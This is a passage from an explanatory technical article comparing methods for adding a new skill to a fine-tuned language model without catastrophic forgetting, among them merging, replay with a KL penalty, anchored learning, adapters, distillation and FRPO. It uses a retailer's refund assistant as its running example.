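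Merging raised Tülu's coding score by 33%, less than retraining (51%) or continued fine-tuning (52%). Continued fine-tuning also lowered general performance by 8%.

The example with two weights shows that merging can miss a solution that joint training finds. The old task works when w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the new one needs w₁ = 3. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0). Training on the old task leads to (1, 1), separate training on the new one leads to (3, 0), and merging gives (1 + 3ω, 1). The best compromise is ω = 1/3, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. Joint training finds (3, −1), where both errors are zero, but no value of ω reaches that point. A model with billions of weights has more room for two changes to coexist without interfering, but this isn't guaranteed.

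When Morrison and colleagues merged science, coding and refusal skills into Tülu at once, its science score fell to 26.6, slightly lower than before they added any science. They traced most of the loss to the other two skills. Merging only coding and refusals lowered the science score to 18.8, although merging either one alone lowered it little. A developer who merges in several uses therefore has to test them together.

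Merging did best on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With all three skills added, the merged model complied with 93% of them, the retrained model with 37% and the fine-tuned model with 16%. But the merged model was also less reliable at refusing harmful requests, with a safety score of 84, compared with 95 for the retrained model and nearly 100 for the fine-tuned one. The safety data contained only refusals, so all three methods taught the model to refuse too much, but merging applied only a fraction of that training. Adding harmless look-alikes to the data might have helped retraining more than any change of method.

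For developers without test data, the paper suggests setting ω to the number of new examples divided by the number of old ones. That gives 0.22 for science. For the retailer, with 20,000 refund conversations and 1,000,000 old ones, it gives 0.02, which would barely change the assistant. The retailer would have to try several values instead.

The study used one 7B model and didn't include preference training or reinforcement learning. It varied the amount of new data in continued fine-tuning but not the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues have since shown how much forgetting gentler settings can prevent, so the drop from 49.9 to 33.7 is probably larger than it has to be.

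The same arithmetic could in principle carry an old alignment phase over to a new base model:

θ_new assistant = θ_new base + (θ_old assistant − θ_old base)

This takes almost no computing, but the two base models need the same architecture, and each weight has to do roughly the same job in both. That is plausible if the supplier made the new base by training the old one further, and unlikely if it started again from random weights. Morrison and colleagues computed this difference for Tülu in one variant of merging, but they applied it to the same base model it was computed from, so their results don't show how well it would transfer to a new one.

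### Replay and a penalty for change

In experiments by Riemer and colleagues, training Qwen models with LoRA lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 15.4 points. They tested two remedies. The first was replay, but they didn't have Qwen's original training data, so they mixed in public web text and trained the model to predict each next token in it. The second was a KL penalty like the one in reinforcement learning, with the starting model as the reference and β setting the penalty's strength.

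| Web texts per new example | β | General points lost | Points gained on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replaying one web text per training example, with a weak penalty, removed more than four fifths of the forgetting without reducing the gain. This doubles the computation. Replaying seven texts per example multiplies it by eight, but with the same penalty this reduced forgetting only from 2.8 to 2.0 points. The penalty also requires the starting model's probabilities. With LoRA, these come from the current model with its adapter switched off, so the penalty takes no extra memory.

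The models already scored highly on the new tasks before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning something as unfamiliar as a refund call. But suppose training raises the probability of a call's opening token from 0.01 to 0.99. The ordinary error on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.01, while a penalty with β = 0.01 adds only 0.045. A weak penalty should therefore mostly hold back changes that barely reduce the error on the new data, such as small shifts in phrasing.

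Web text contains few delivery conversations and none of the retailer's own refusals, so the retailer should replay its old conversations if it still has them. Riemer and colleagues also had the model write its own replay examples, but these were too similar to make much difference.

### Learning from a fine-tuned copy in stages

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, propose a method called anchored learning, which uses no old data:

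1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the new task in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Return to the original model. For each token in the new data, average its raw scores with those of the frozen copy. The resulting probabilities are the "anchor".
3. Train the model to match the anchor for five passes through the data.
4. Build a new anchor from the updated model and repeat, for five rounds in total.

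Suppose the original assistant opens a reply with a refund call 1% of the time and the fine-tuned copy does so 99% of the time. With equal weights, the first anchor is 50%. If the assistant matches each anchor exactly, the next four are 91%, 97%, 98% and 99%.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM (synthetic math problems) and MedCalc (medical calculations). The other scores are averages over the same six tests of knowledge, coding and arithmetic.

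| Method | iGSM | Other tests | MedCalc | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 | 57.1 | 13.3 | 57.1 |
| SFT | 100.0 | 1.7 | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| SFT, a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.8 |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty | 60.6 | 11.9 | 35.6 | 9.2 |
| Anchored learning | 93.6 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary SFT came from lowering the learning rate, and anchored learning added three or four points on the other tests. The difference was much larger on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where SFT at the lower rate reached 64.8% on iGSM, while anchored learning reached 99.4% with no loss on the other tests.

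The paper explains this by proving that each anchor stays within a limited KL divergence of the current model. But the proof only limits the divergence at each step, not the total change over many steps. If the model matched every anchor exactly, it would converge on the fine-tuned copy, which had forgotten nearly everything. A more likely explanation is that the model imitates the copy only on text from the new task, so it can learn how the copy solves iGSM problems without also losing its own coding ability.

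The fixed KL penalty did badly here, although it worked well for Riemer and colleagues. Wang and colleagues blame a constant conflict between learning the task and staying close to the original model, but that doesn't explain why the penalised model also forgot so much. They report only one penalty strength. They also trained all the weights on tasks the model could barely do, whereas Riemer's team trained small adapters on tasks their model already did fairly well. The retailer would have to test several penalty strengths on its own data.

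Anchored learning slows forgetting but doesn't stop it. After the model had trained on iGSM, MedCalc and instruction-following in turn, its iGSM score had fallen from 93.6 to 70.0, and its MedCalc score from 51.2 to 29.7. With SFT at the lower learning rate, they fell to 33.0 and 15.7. Anchored learning takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as SFT.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use intermediate versions of the model in another way. They run SFT once, save ten checkpoints and have each one answer every training prompt. Then they train the starting model on a mix of 75% checkpoint answers and 25% original answers. No program checks whether the checkpoint answers are correct. This could be a serious flaw for refunds, because early checkpoints will get many of them wrong, but the retailer could filter the answers with its ledger script.

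Khan and colleagues think forgetting sets in as the model's predictions drift away from the fixed training answers. In their example, a 1.5B model trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 66.9% to 45.2% on a science test. Its error on held-out MATH problems was lowest at step 1,000 and then rose, as they expected. But two thirds of the drop on the science test had already happened by then, so a developer who waited for the error to rise would have stopped too late to prevent most of it.

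### A separate adapter for each use

The retailer could also train a refund adapter and switch it on only for refund requests. The assistant would handle all other requests with its original weights, exactly as before. Riemer's results show that the original behavior is preserved only while the adapter is off, which limits Transformer's comparison of adapters to sticky notes that leave a cookbook's text intact.

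Adapters are small enough that many can be stored. Riemer's adapter for the 7B model had about 15 million weights, or 0.22% of the model's size. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up roughly 30 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the model.

But the system needs a label for each request. A small classifier could supply it, or the customer could press a "refund" button. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of delivery questions correctly without the refund adapter and 80% with it. If the classifier sends 4% of delivery questions to the adapter by mistake, accuracy on delivery questions drops to 94.4%. A missed refund request does less harm, because the assistant without the adapter hands it to a human colleague.

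Requests that combine uses are harder to handle. A customer may write that half her order is late and she wants her money back for the other half. Neither the old weights nor the refund adapter was trained to handle both parts together, and adding a third or fourth use creates more such combinations. When the supplier releases a new base model, the retailer has to retrain and retest every adapter.

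### Using the old model to restore lost behaviour

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes mid-training, which adds knowledge, for example from internal documents. The company, which sells a service for fine-tuning models, tested what happens when mid-training comes after post-training. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on company documents. They then measured how well it answered questions about the documents and how well it followed instructions. Yiran's notes on the experiment give these scores:

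| Model | Company questions | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last step, the damaged model wrote responses to ordinary chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B served as its teacher. The updates used the same token-by-token signal that Z.ai used to repair GLM-5.

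Distillation brought instruction-following back to within two points of the original. The score on company questions also rose, from 36% to 41%, though the teacher had not been trained on the documents. The model may have learned more facts than it could express until it could answer questions properly again. That would resemble the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, but the notes give no margins of error, so part of the five-point gain could be noise.

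The responses have to be generated anew during training, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. In another test at Thinking Machines, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own outputs made it worse at following instructions.

For the retailer, this method requires the deployed assistant and a supply of old customer messages, but no old answers. The retailer must separate out refund requests, because the old assistant would favour handing those customers to a colleague, and distilling that behaviour would undo the new skill. It could train a specialist refund model separately and use it as the teacher for those requests only. Large developers already combine teachers in this way. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers.

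Distillation also suffers from stale responses. In *AsyncOPD*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on mathematics with a 30B teacher and varied how old the responses were. With fresh responses, reverse KL, which weights tokens by the student's probabilities, gave better accuracy than forward KL, which weights them by the teacher's. As the responses got older, reverse KL fell behind forward KL.

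Part of Kang and colleagues' fix is to recompute the training signal with the current student just before each update, without clipping it. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the student gave it 0.2 when writing the response. The stored signal is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which pushes the token's probability up strongly. If the student has since reached 0.8, the correct signal is zero. Their approach worked better than two methods designed for reinforcement learning on stale data. Their full asynchronous system processed data 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as one that waits for fresh responses, with similar accuracy.

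### Preparing a model for later training

All these methods act during or after the new training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the reinforcement learning that comes before it. Their method, FRPO, raises the lowest reward among all policies within a certain average KL divergence of the current one, rather than maximising only the current policy's reward. It does this because later fine-tuning could produce any of those policies.

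No program could search all those policies, but the problem has an exact solution. The worst policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(−r/λ), so responses with low rewards become more common. Apart from the usual KL penalty, training then maximises

−λ · log E[ e^(−r/λ) ],

averaged over prompts. The number λ sets how much low rewards count. As it grows, the formula approaches the ordinary average reward and the method becomes GRPO.

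Suppose one policy earns 0.7 on every response, and another earns 1 on 80% of its responses and 0 on the rest. The second has a higher average, 0.8, and with λ = 2 it also has a higher robust score, 0.76 against 0.70. With λ = 0.2 its robust score falls to 0.32 while the first policy's stays at 0.70, so training would favour the first. The reasoning is that later fine-tuning can easily make a common mistake more common, but has more difficulty doing so with a rare one.

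To test this, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO or FRPO, and both versions reached 73.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then fine-tuned each version on 25,000 coding examples. The GRPO version fell to 42.3% in mathematics and the FRPO version to 64.5%. Their coding scores were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%, so FRPO preserved more mathematical ability without hindering the model from learning to code. In separate experiments, FRPO also preserved more of a model's refusals after ordinary fine-tuning.

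The result depends on λ. The best value was 2 for mathematics and 0.2 for refusals, and with λ = 10 the mathematics score after training on coding was only 44.5%. The paper's formula for λ is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the largest KL divergence that the developer expects from later training. The developer therefore has to guess ρ before that training has been planned.

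FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO, but the model has to be trained with it before the new use is added. A retailer that runs its own reinforcement learning could adopt it for the next alignment phase, while one that buys a finished model depends on its supplier to have used it.

### Do the weights have to change?

The retailer may not need any of this if it can put everything the assistant needs to know about refunds into the prompt or a searchable memory. Dwarkesh Patel explains the argument for this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), before arguing against it. The argument starts from the common claim that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into a context window (the text a model can process at once), the model could learn the job by reading. Lambert holds a similar view,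 and Transformer quotes him as saying that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel objects that this experience is lost unless it is used to update the weights. By his estimate, a laboratory spends 30% to 50% of its computing on serving users, which does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet only deployment reveals what people use a model for and where it goes wrong. He also doubts that simulated practice can replace this experience, because many jobs don't allow thousands of identical attempts. For example, a simulated shop that replays the same refund a thousand times can't reproduce the effect of a generous refund on a customer's loyalty over the next year.

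Memory also limits how much text a model can use at once. To avoid reprocessing earlier text, the model stores intermediate results for every token. A model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. If each number and each weight takes two bytes, that is 131 kilobytes per token, and after about 122,000 tokens the stored results take up more memory than the weights. A refund policy of a few thousand tokens fits easily, but a year of conversations would take too much memory. The retailer can instead search those conversations and give the model only the relevant ones, which works if the search finds the right cases.

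Some lessons could go in the prompt instead of the weights. For example, staff could read a year of refund disputes and add ten rules to the prompt, which would pass on much of the experience in a form they can inspect and correct. Patel's argument is more convincing for judgment that nobody can write down.

Baseten, a company that sells services for running and training models, takes a different position in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026). It calls continual learning essentially solved for narrow tasks such as summarising documents, because a company can collect data and fine-tune again whenever the task shifts. It considers continual learning much harder for an assistant that works like an employee, since nobody can list all its tasks in advance and it may receive an instruction only once. Baseten therefore expects many small specialist models, with a router choosing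 between them, and it sells the infrastructure for such a system.

Baseten's claim about narrow tasks is reasonable when the task stays the same. Baseten also says that ten fine-tunes on 100,000 examples each hardly differ in practice from one on a million. That can hold if all ten batches contain the same kind of example, but if each batch adds a new use, the order matters a great deal, as the losses in *TRACE* show. The retailer's assistant falls between Baseten's two cases because its tasks are narrow but one model has to do all of them.

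The retailer could settle much of this for refunds by putting the tool's description, the policy and a few worked examples into the prompt and running the deployed assistant in the simulated shop. If the assistant already handles most cases correctly, training can improve it only a little.

### What each method requires

The table compares the methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the new data. All of them also require testing on old and new uses.

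| Method | Old data | Old model | Label for each request | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No | Yes, and its base model | No | Little, since merging itself is cheap |
| Transferring a weight difference | No | Yes, and its base model | No | Almost none |
| Replay with a KL penalty | Yes, or similar text | Yes, for the penalty | No | About double with one old text per new example |
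| Anchored learning | No | Yes, as the starting point | No | 1.5 to 2 times as much |
| Training on checkpoints' answers | No | Yes, as the starting point | No | A second training run and ten sets of answers |
| Separate adapters | No | Yes, unchanged in service | Yes | A classifier in service |
| Distillation from the old model | Prompts only | Yes, as the teacher | Only for training prompts | Writing and scoring new responses |
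| FRPO | No, but the developer must use it in the earlier stage | Yes, trained with FRPO | No | None beyond GRPO |
| Prompt and memory | No | Yes, unchanged in service | No | No training, but more text to process per request |
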